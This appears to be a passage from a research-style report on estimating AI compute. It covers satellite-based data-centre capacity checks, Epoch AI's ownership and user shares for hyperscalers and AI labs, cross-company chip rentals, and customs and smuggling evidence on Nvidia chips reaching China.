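The method is better at exposing exaggeration, because a site can't run more chips than it can cool. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI's imagery showed only about 350 MW of cooling capacity. The site passed a gigawatt of IT power later that year.

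### How early a large site becomes visible

Most large sites are visible for more than a year before they open. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Horinger's first building took 20 months from land clearing. But at Colossus 2, work began beside an existing building in late February 2025, and the first 110,000 chips were running by about 19 October, less than eight months later.

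Cleared land doesn't show what will be built on it, though, and the cooling equipment that identifies an AI data centre arrives late. At Abilene, chillers were in place three months before Building 1 opened. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers on 8 September, only six weeks before the site started up. Permits can give earlier warning, but local governments differ in what they publish, and the builder may change the plan.

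Analysts also need detailed images from the right dates. Images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are free and frequent but too coarse to show fans. Epoch AI lists only five high-resolution images of Abilene, so it bases several of the opening dates for buildings there on company statements or on how long earlier buildings took.

### Tenants and workloads

A data centre can gain a new tenant without any visible change, because tenants use the chips over a network. Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, and satellite images don't show how they divide it. Contracts can also change during construction. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft later partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Even at Omaha, where the cooling estimate matched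 the permit almost exactly, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks that entry "speculative".

Images show even less about the workload, because fans turn and vapour rises during both training and inference. A power meter would help only a little. Epoch AI notes that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a reading of 70% would be normal and would not show which computations the chips had run.

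## Who owns the chips and who uses them

To find out who owns AI chips and who rents them, researchers use company accounts, executives' statements to investors, and the prospectuses that companies publish before listing their shares. Epoch AI keeps separate datasets of owners and users. The evidence on owners is better because sellers record their sales, while a company that moves its chips from one use to another does not have to tell anyone.

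### Dividing sales among owners

Epoch AI starts from its sales totals and divides each designer's chips among the buyers. This is simple for custom chips. Epoch credits all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because they have many buyers and Nvidia doesn't publish a list of them.

Nvidia discloses its largest customers' combined purchases. For several quarters of 2025, it attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to large cloud providers, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it attributed slightly over half to the top five, including Meta.

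Financial analysts have estimated how that half divides among the companies. On average, they attribute 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024 to Microsoft. Data centres brought in about 88% of that total, and Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft bought no gaming cards, which puts its share of data-centre revenue at about 21%. The same adjustment gives Meta 11% and Amazon and Google 8% each.

Epoch AI then compares these shares with the companies' capital spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, the fraction of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen even though Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%. It also raised Amazon's and Google's shares to about 9% each and put Oracle's at 7–8%, mainly to make the shares add up to what Nvidia had disclosed.

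The last step converts revenue to chips. The largest buyers pay 5–10% less than other customers, so they get more chips for their money:

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If hyperscalers make up half the market, their discount gets them about 3–6% more chips than you would estimate from their share of revenue.

CoreWeave's chips are much easier to count because the company has disclosed figures for both chips and power. It is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that concentrate on AI. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 MW, or 1,472 watts per chip, which fits the H100 and H200. Epoch AI estimates that it owned about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, or 852,000 H100e. At typical rental prices, the chips it had running should have brought in about $4.9 billion that year, close to the $5.1 billion in revenue that CoreWeave reported.

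Epoch AI can't assign roughly a quarter of Nvidia chips to an owner, so it puts them in a category called "Other". Neoclouds probably own most of these chips. The category also includes Tesla, which disclosed 120,000 H100e.

### The 71% figure

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total, with almost 4 million of that from TPUs. Meta had about 2.3 million, which leaves roughly 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. CoreWeave had about 4% of the world total and xAI, now part of SpaceX, about 3%. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

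As of late November 2026, these are the latest shares Epoch AI has published. It left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not final. The method will need to change for 2026 because Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of TPUs for itself. TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter, so if 25% belonged to someone else, crediting them all to Google would assign 500,000 H100e to the wrong owner.

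A double-counting error changed the five companies' estimated share by several percentage points. Epoch AI originally reported in its newsletter that they controlled about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. On 15 April 2026, it corrected how it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips. It had credited them to Oracle without properly subtracting them from "Other", so about 1 million H100e were counted twice, inflating the world total by about 5%.

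The error did not affect the count of the hyperscalers' own chips. If they had 14.2 million H100e, that was 68% of the inflated total of 21 million and 71% of the correct total of 20 million. The correction therefore seems to account for most or all of the difference between the two published shares. Errors of this size would not overturn the conclusion that five companies own most of the world's AI compute, but they could undermine a claim that the companies' share rose by two or three points in a quarter.

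When two companies' intervals overlap, Epoch AI warns against inferring that the smaller owner could plausibly be the larger. The overlap may come mainly from uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold. If Nvidia sold more than expected, both companies probably own more, and their order stays the same.

"Ownership" is informal here too. Epoch AI tries to identify which companies control compute, and it advises against using its figures to value anyone's assets. For instance, it credits all of Colossus 2 to xAI, although outside investors own part of the site. It counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so its dataset shows OpenAI and Anthropic owning almost no chips.

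### OpenAI's compute, worked through

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert the 2025 figure into a number of chips.

OpenAI didn't specify whether 1.9 GW was IT power or included cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI assigns a 90% probability to it being IT power, partly because the industry usually quotes IT power and partly because the alternative implies surprisingly few chips, just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI also allows for rounding and a possible small error in OpenAI's total. Its median estimate is 1,950 MW of IT power, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

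The next step needs the power per chip and the mix of chips. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips in 2025 and reportedly rents them on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions resemble what Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier. By the end of 2025, that gives about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip. Adding 14% to the server power per chip, as at Abilene, then gives the number of chips that 1,950 MW can supply:

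| Chips | Server power per chip | IT power per chip | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1,275 W | 1,453 W | about 680,000 | about 680,000 |
| Blackwell | 1,833 W | 2,090 W | about 460,000 | about 1,160,000 |

This simplified version adds up to 1.84 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Part of the difference arises because the simplified version leaves out OpenAI's older A100s, which do much less computing per watt.

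OpenAI's spending provides a second estimate. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew at a steady rate, it reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses rental prices at the time to convert the year-end rate into chips, and gets 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. At $24 billion a year, that figure implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour.

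The two estimates use different evidence and differ by only 6%, so they are a good check on each other. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate from spending is 506,000 H100e and the estimate from power is 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power figure because OpenAI disclosed it for a specific date, while the same yearly bill could result from many different patterns of growth.

### The other four developers

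No other developer has disclosed as much, and Epoch AI had to start from a different kind of evidence for each:

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A competitor's estimate of its power |
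| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Two known sites |

The figure for Anthropic comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to make its competitor look small, and Epoch AI widened the estimate to 1.0–1.9 GW. About half of that power probably went to Trainium2 chips. Allowing for their lower efficiency gives about 865 H100e per megawatt and a total of 1.19 million H100e.

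Anthropic's spending doesn't fit this very well. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's bill, although the memo implies that it had 74% of OpenAI's power. Its chips may have been cheaper, or much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year. Anthropic seems to have had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at the two Amazon campuses in Indiana and Mississippi alone, and it rented many other chips from Amazon and Google. Its total was therefore probably above a million H100e, but the exact figure is much less certain than OpenAI's.

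SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the easiest of the four developers to account for. Its Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 sites had about 554,000 H100e, and it probably rented or ran about 60,000 more elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the total as 615,000. The documentation gives 635,000, with a one-in-three chance that part of the next group of chips at Colossus 2 was already running.

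Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory use chips that belong to their parent companies. Epoch AI first reduces Google's 5 million H100e to 3.4 million, because some of them were still waiting for installation. It then has to decide how much of this DeepMind used. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud. That half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models, so DeepMind gets part of it as well:

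DeepMind's share = 0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%

The 35% is DeepMind's estimated share of the cloud half, and the 57% is its estimated share of the rest. Both figures involve a lot of guesswork. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute, which would leave little for Google's other internal uses if Google's statement about Cloud is right.

Meta probably had 1.7 million of its 2.3 million H100e running. It uses some of its AI chips for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory uses about half of the running chips, with a range of 33–80%, and calls this estimate "pretty rough". Adding about 90,000 H100e that Meta may have rented brings the laboratory's total to about 1 million.

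OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is therefore uncertain. If DeepMind used two-thirds of Google's running chips instead of 46%, it had about 2.3 million H100e, well ahead of OpenAI.

### Cloud partners and parent companies

The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic depends on how one treats models that a cloud company serves to its own customers. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models and runs them on its own chips. OpenAI didn't pay for those chips, and before 2026 it counted only its 20% share of the revenue. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve its Claude models, counts all the revenue, and pays the cloud companies a share.

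Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so Anthropic's total includes the compute that cloud providers use to serve its models, while OpenAI's total probably excludes such compute. It makes up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total, and including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. On the published figures, OpenAI had 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. The ratio is 1.6 if cloud-served models are left out for both companies, and up to 1.8 if they are included for both.

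It isn't obvious which of these is right. Counting the chips that serve OpenAI's models at Microsoft helps show how widely those models run. But OpenAI may be unable to move these chips to research, so counting them reveals little about what it could train next. They also matter less to OpenAI's income since April 2026, when a renegotiation ended its share of the revenue they generate.

A laboratory inside a larger company may be able to get more chips without buying or renting any. At the end of 2025, about 1.8 million of Google's running H100e were doing work for someone other than DeepMind. Google had promised some of these to cloud customers, but its managers could reassign others by changing an internal budget, which would leave no record in sales, leases or construction permits. An overseer who treated DeepMind's current allocation as its upper limit would therefore underestimate how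 large a sudden training run could be.

### Renting from a rival

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, although its own AI business, SpaceXAI, competes with Anthropic. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100e, equal to 44% of the compute SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. These chips changed users without being moved. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October, probably equivalent to another 280,000 H100e. Google was already one of Anthropic's main suppliers, so it is now both a supplier to Anthropic and, like Anthropic, a customer of SpaceX.

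Such agreements can end quickly. Anthropic was to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The terms then changed. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's reading of Anthropic's revised prospectus, describes two agreements that together cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other.

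Outsiders can sometimes trace a rental by comparing the two companies' accounts. Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 without naming the supplier. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Larger deals can be harder to trace. Cape Fear Advisors points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic's deals with Google and Amazon are probably its two largest, but they appear in those suppliers' accounts only as part of much bigger totals.

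Signed contracts are also poor evidence of compute in use. Anthropic had about $895 billion of commitments of all kinds. For $214 billion of these, one side could still cancel or the supplier first had to secure money, facilities or permits. Almost none of that $214 billion is due before October 2027.

Anthropic nonetheless intends to depend less on its competitors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes its "Anthropic Direct" programme, in which partners provide and manage data centres while Anthropic leases the chips. Anthropic would have more say over dedicated sites but would still not own most of the hardware. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026, the company had signed $321 billion of leases that had not yet started but had spent only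 $482 million on property and equipment that year.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but they can rent them under current US law, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026). It gives the example of Tencent, which made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200 chips. These equal about 37,500 H100e. In Epoch AI's ownership data, these chips are listed under the provider, so they aren't part of China's 5%.

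Nobody has a good count of these rentals. King (2026) estimates them at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* The upper bound starts from the 20 million H100e that companies had sold by the end of 2025. Subtracting chips owned by Chinese buyers and by companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million, and subtracting those used by leading American developers leaves about 11 million. King then subtracts the part of the "Other" category that seems not to be for rent, which leaves 9 million.

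The upper bound is what Chinese companies could rent if no other customer wanted any of the capacity, and it is hardly plausible as an estimate. The lower bound comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound if the reports are accurate, and cites a ChinaTalk simulation that gives about 1 million.

Even the lower bound may include some chips that Chinese companies can't use yet. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* describes a plan under which Aolani would buy the chips, about 90,000 H100e, for ByteDance to use. But Aolani told reporters that it was operating only about $100 million of hardware at the time, or 4% of the planned $2.5 billion. On the other hand, the lower bound leaves out any unreported deals.

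ChinaTalk also estimated demand, meaning how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models. It arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, almost the same as its count of supply, which includes rented chips. The two analysts didn't share their numbers until both had finished, which makes the agreement more interesting. But the analyst who estimated demand admits to a lot of guesswork, and both estimates could be wrong by the same amount.

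Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's 20 million H100e, or a little more than 1 million. Adding 670,000 rented H100e raises the compute available to them by more than 60%, to between 8% and 9% of the world total. If they rented 1 million, their share would be about 10%. In either case, Chinese companies together would still have had less compute than Google owned.

### Concentration by owner and by user

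Published shares for owners and users often have different denominators. The 71% refers to all chips sold, about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, while the estimates for developers count only chips that were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. The table uses that total for both:

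| Company | Share as owner | Share used by its AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 21–25% | 10% |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 11% | 6% |
| SpaceX (SpaceXAI) | 3% | 4% |
| CoreWeave | 5% | none listed |
| OpenAI | almost none | 11% |
| Anthropic | almost none | 7% |
| Five hyperscalers | about 71% | not applicable |
| Five developers | not applicable | 38% |

Google's range comes from two Epoch AI estimates of how many of its chips were running. The 71% figure is based on the assumption that the hyperscalers' chips were as likely to be running as everyone else's.

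The five hyperscalers owned almost twice as much as the five developers used. The hyperscalers had roughly 11.4 million H100e running, of which the developers used at most 5.4 million. At least 6 million did other work, such as recommending posts and advertisements, running smaller companies' models or serving other cloud customers. The developers' share is also low because the data leave out everyone else who trains large models, including Chinese developers and the internal teams at Microsoft and Amazon.

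The installation delay affects the estimates for users more than those for owners. If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million H100e were running, which raises OpenAI's share from 11% to almost 15%. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta would fall because they depend on the same delay, so the five developers' combined share would rise only to about 47%.

Use is probably becoming more concentrated. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI presents this as a naive illustration, since chip production would eventually limit their growth. But spending in 2026 has gone in that direction so far. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute, three times as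 much as in 2025. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025.

### Title, contract and control

Saying that a company "has" a chip can mean that it holds legal title, that a contract entitles it to use the chip, or that it has operational control. Operational control is itself often divided, because the company that can cut off the power is seldom the one that decides what to run:

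| Chips | Legal title | Right to use them | Can cut them off | Decides what to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX | Anthropic | SpaceX | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Google's chips for Gemini research | Google | Google DeepMind, by internal allocation | Google | Google DeepMind |
| Planned ByteDance chips in Malaysia | Aolani | ByteDance | Aolani or its data-centre operator | ByteDance |

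Legal title to the chips matters least for most oversight. The holders may be investors who have no contact with the machines, and a lender could take title if the owner defaults on a loan secured by the chips. Title does help an overseer find chips, because the overseer can use sales records to trace them to the buyer.

An inspection depends on operational control of the chips, and an inspector may need both the company running the site and its tenant because they share that control. The company running the site can open the building and show how many chips are there. It also knows roughly how much a tenant uses, and Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers could learn about its business and compute needs this way. But the tenant normally has the records of what it trained. An agreement with the five hyperscalers could therefore cover most of the world's chips without giving an inspector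 the information needed to tell one training run from another.

To shut off access, a government would also go to whoever runs the site. SpaceX could disconnect Anthropic within minutes, though doing so before the notice period ended would presumably breach the contract unless the law required it. Rented chips are easier to control than exported ones in this respect. A government with influence over a cloud provider in Malaysia can have it cut off a Chinese tenant, but it can't do the same with chips the tenant has bought and installed in China. The provider first has to know who the tenant is, and a customer can conceal its identity by renting through another company.

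Who should be liable depends on what the law is trying to prevent. A bill in the US Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS treat remote access as an export. According to the Carnegie Endowment, cloud providers would then have to check their buyers and end users or risk civil and criminal penalties. This would put the duty on the company that can refuse access, whoever owns the chips. If a model causes harm, it seems more natural to hold the developer responsible, since it chose to train and release the model. The hardest case may be a model served by a cloud partner. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers and OpenAI no longer shares in the revenue, so an injured customer would have reason to sue either company.

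## Customs records and smuggling cases

Customs records can show which country chips went to, unlike a chip company's revenue. When goods cross a border, the trader declares what they are, what they are worth and where they are going, and governments publish the totals. The records cover most of the world and don't depend on anyone finding a particular data centre. The Federal Reserve (2026) has a monthly series of the world's AI-related imports starting in January 2022. It treats its data on China's AI clusters only as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

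### From product codes to national shares

No customs code is reserved for AI chips. Traders declare goods under the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes whose first six digits are the same in every country that uses it. According to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, Nvidia classifies its AI servers under 8471.50 and its AI accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, a code for computer parts. Many other goods share these codes, so the codes alone can't distinguish an AI server from a cheap laptop. World Trade Atlas, a website that groups trade data by such codes, warns against treating its figures as counts of AI chips.

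Longer national codes help somewhat. Waugh's *Trade in AI-Related Products* used a language model to pick out the ten-digit US codes for products that go into AI infrastructure. These products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Their imports had grown by 73% since 2023, while all other imports had grown by 3%. The large difference suggests that the sorting worked, but the group covers everything used to build and run AI infrastructure, not only chips.

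Customs values also have to be converted into numbers of chips, and the result depends heavily on the chip model. A shipment worth $100 million could hold about 2,700 B200s at $37,500 each, or 8,000 H20s at $12,500 each. The B200s would provide about 6,700 H100-equivalents and the H20s only 1,200. A price rise also looks the same in these records as a rise in the number of chips shipped.

Many chips cross several borders before anyone uses them. Waugh found that Mexico is a key market for both US imports and US exports of AI products, as one would expect if companies send components there and buy back finished servers. Adding up every country's imports would count those chips more than once. An analyst can reduce the problem by subtracting exports:

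chips remaining in a country = imports + domestic production − exports

The calculation works only if exporters truthfully declare what they ship. A chip that enters Malaysia legally and leaves under a false description still counts as being in Malaysia. Even accurate records can be hard to interpret. When chip shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia rose 366% in March 2025, a commentator quoted by Tom's Hardware suggested that buyers might have been stocking up before new US export rules took effect in May, or that companies in Malaysia might have been processing the goods before sending them elsewhere.

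Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) gives the best available national shares of AI compute. It summarises a database that combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% in all other countries.

The US share is close to the 75% that Pilz and colleagues found in their list of AI supercomputers, which is reassuring because they used a different kind of evidence. Their figure for China was 15%, 1.5 times the customs-based one, but it came from much sparser data.

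Counts of chips in China also depend on where the analyst draws the border. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. Because Hong Kong has its own customs authority, an analyst could count these chips, equal to 600,000 H100e, as inside or outside China. The chips were also not in use while in storage.

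### Two records of the same trade

A declared shipment normally leaves two records, one in the country it leaves and one in the country it enters. Comparing them can expose goods hidden from one country's customs authority. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* makes this comparison for servers. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

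Smuggling could produce a gap like this because the exporter and the importer face different laws. US export controls restrict sending advanced chips to China, so an exporter in Malaysia has a reason to misdescribe the goods or name another destination. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), selling these chips within China is not illegal, so the importer has less to hide.

The gap could also have innocent explanations. Import values usually include freight and insurance and export values usually don't, but if these added 10%, they would explain only $60 million of the $3.2 billion gap. Routing could explain much more. Import records often name the country where goods were made, so if a Malaysian-made server went to Singapore first, China could record it as coming from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Singapore, though a smuggler might use the same route. Some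 of the servers may not have contained restricted chips at all. Juniewicz claims only that the gap is "consistent with" about $3 billion of smuggling, which seems as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

The alleged smuggling cases with both a value and a chip mix available imply prices of roughly $15,000 to $25,000 per H100e. At those prices, if the whole $3.2 billion gap consists of smuggled AI servers, 130,000 to 210,000 H100e were smuggled along one route over two years.

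Records of individual shipments give firmer evidence about much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. According to Chinese government records, universities and research institutions also bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, bundled into much larger contracts. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named and believes that the true volume is larger. Smugglers have reason not to name the chips, so this method is better for finding smuggling routes than for measuring volume.

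An accurate export record can also go out of date. After a server with banned Nvidia chips was found in Shanghai, its maker, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). Customs data could have been correct when the server reached Malaysia and wrong soon afterwards. Location verification is intended to address this problem. The term covers any method of confirming that an exported chip is at the location given in its licence or by its owner.

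### What the smuggling cases allege

Indictments and investigative journalism provide evidence about particular batches of chips. Epoch AI compiled allegations from 2024 and 2025 that chips had left legal supply chains for China, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Two cases account for 89% of the total:

| Case | Chips | H100e | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | Indictment |
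| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | Press reports of missing stock |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Nine other cases | about 25,000 | about 28,000 | Indictments and press reports |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors accuse several of the server maker's employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which sent them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, from April and May 2025. Assuming the same mix of chips, that would be about 29,000 H100e, compared with 141,000 for the full $2.5 billion. But they also allege that the front company could not store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers did.

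Most of the allegations have not been proved in court. The Hao Global plea deal is much stronger evidence than an indictment, but it covers only 0.6% of the computing power in the table.

There is no longer serious dispute that some smuggling happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules. His testimony doesn't help estimate how much smuggling occurs.

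### Megaspeed and the stock check

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, including to Chinese customers. The suspicion about it rests largely on a stock check, which compares what a company has received with what inspectors find on its premises:

unexplained chips = chips received − chips legitimately sold or stored elsewhere − chips found on site

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The difference is at least 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports, worth $1.7 billion at the implied average price of about $34,000 each.

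The public figures don't show what happened to the 50,000 missing chips. Some could have been in a warehouse or on a ship, and Megaspeed could have sold others to a legitimate buyer. Any servers that arrived after Nvidia's count would also look missing. Inconsistent units could also affect the total, since Nvidia has sometimes counted a Blackwell package as one chip and sometimes as two. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 reached China.

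A list of serial numbers would settle much of this by showing which machines were missing and preventing anyone from counting one machine at two sites. In November 2026 the company announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. How much the audit proves will depend on who carries it out and whether they can match the machines to import records.

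A single inspection also has limits. In another case on Epoch AI's list, a broker said that a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection. Nvidia wanted to ensure that the buyer installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still includes the order's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions.

The official record on Megaspeed gives grounds for suspicion but does not establish guilt. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) sets out the timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents carried out an on-site check with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

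In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not state that any had taken place. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, updated on 1 December, lists no public charges. Megaspeed has said that no verifiable evidence supports the press reports.

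Nvidia may not have cut off Megaspeed's supply of its chips by ending direct sales. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia hardware after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company. Nvidia's sales records might not show such imports, because Megaspeed reportedly also bought from another supplier, Aivres. Import records can therefore help check a chip designer's account of its customers.

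### From known cases to a total

A list of cases includes some false or exaggerated allegations and omits whatever nobody noticed. Epoch AI adjusts for both:

smuggled total = alleged amount × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The first adjustment starts with the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the two large cases, about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. The other cases add 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80% of reporting is accurate, which reduces the total to 153,000 H100e.

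The detection rate matters much more. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25%. This was influenced by estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects detection to be better than for some other illicit trades, such as drugs, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can use financial records to uncover earlier shipments. Its 90% interval is 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote.

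The table applies different detection rates to the 153,000 H100e. Epoch AI blends its result with a second estimate of about 700,000 H100e, based on the resale market in China. The last column holds that second estimate fixed and gives it an illustrative weight of 40%.

| Detection rate | Total from cases alone | Blended with the resale estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million H100e | 1.20 million H100e |
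| 25% | 610,000 | 650,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 430,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 395,000 |

Lowering the assumed detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the case-based total by eight. Epoch AI's full model gives 530,000 H100e for this half, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, nearly the same range as in the table. The uncertainty is therefore mostly about detection. Another large indictment wouldn't necessarily reduce it, because a new case could mean either that smuggling is more common than previously thought or that investigators are catching more of it.

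A single detection rate for all smuggling is also questionable. A scheme that moves $2.5 billion of servers involves more people, banks and paperwork than one that moves a few dozen chips, so it is probably more likely to be caught. Nearly all the known smuggled computing power comes from two very large cases. If investigators catch most schemes of that size, dividing those cases by 25% exaggerates the total. But some large investigations may still be secret. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public.

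### Counting sellers in China

The second half of the estimate starts with sellers in China. They don't have to hide from their own government, so they advertise, and journalists can find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. The next month the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and interviewed 11. One seller said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

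Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells in a year, then allows for chips that bypass the market:

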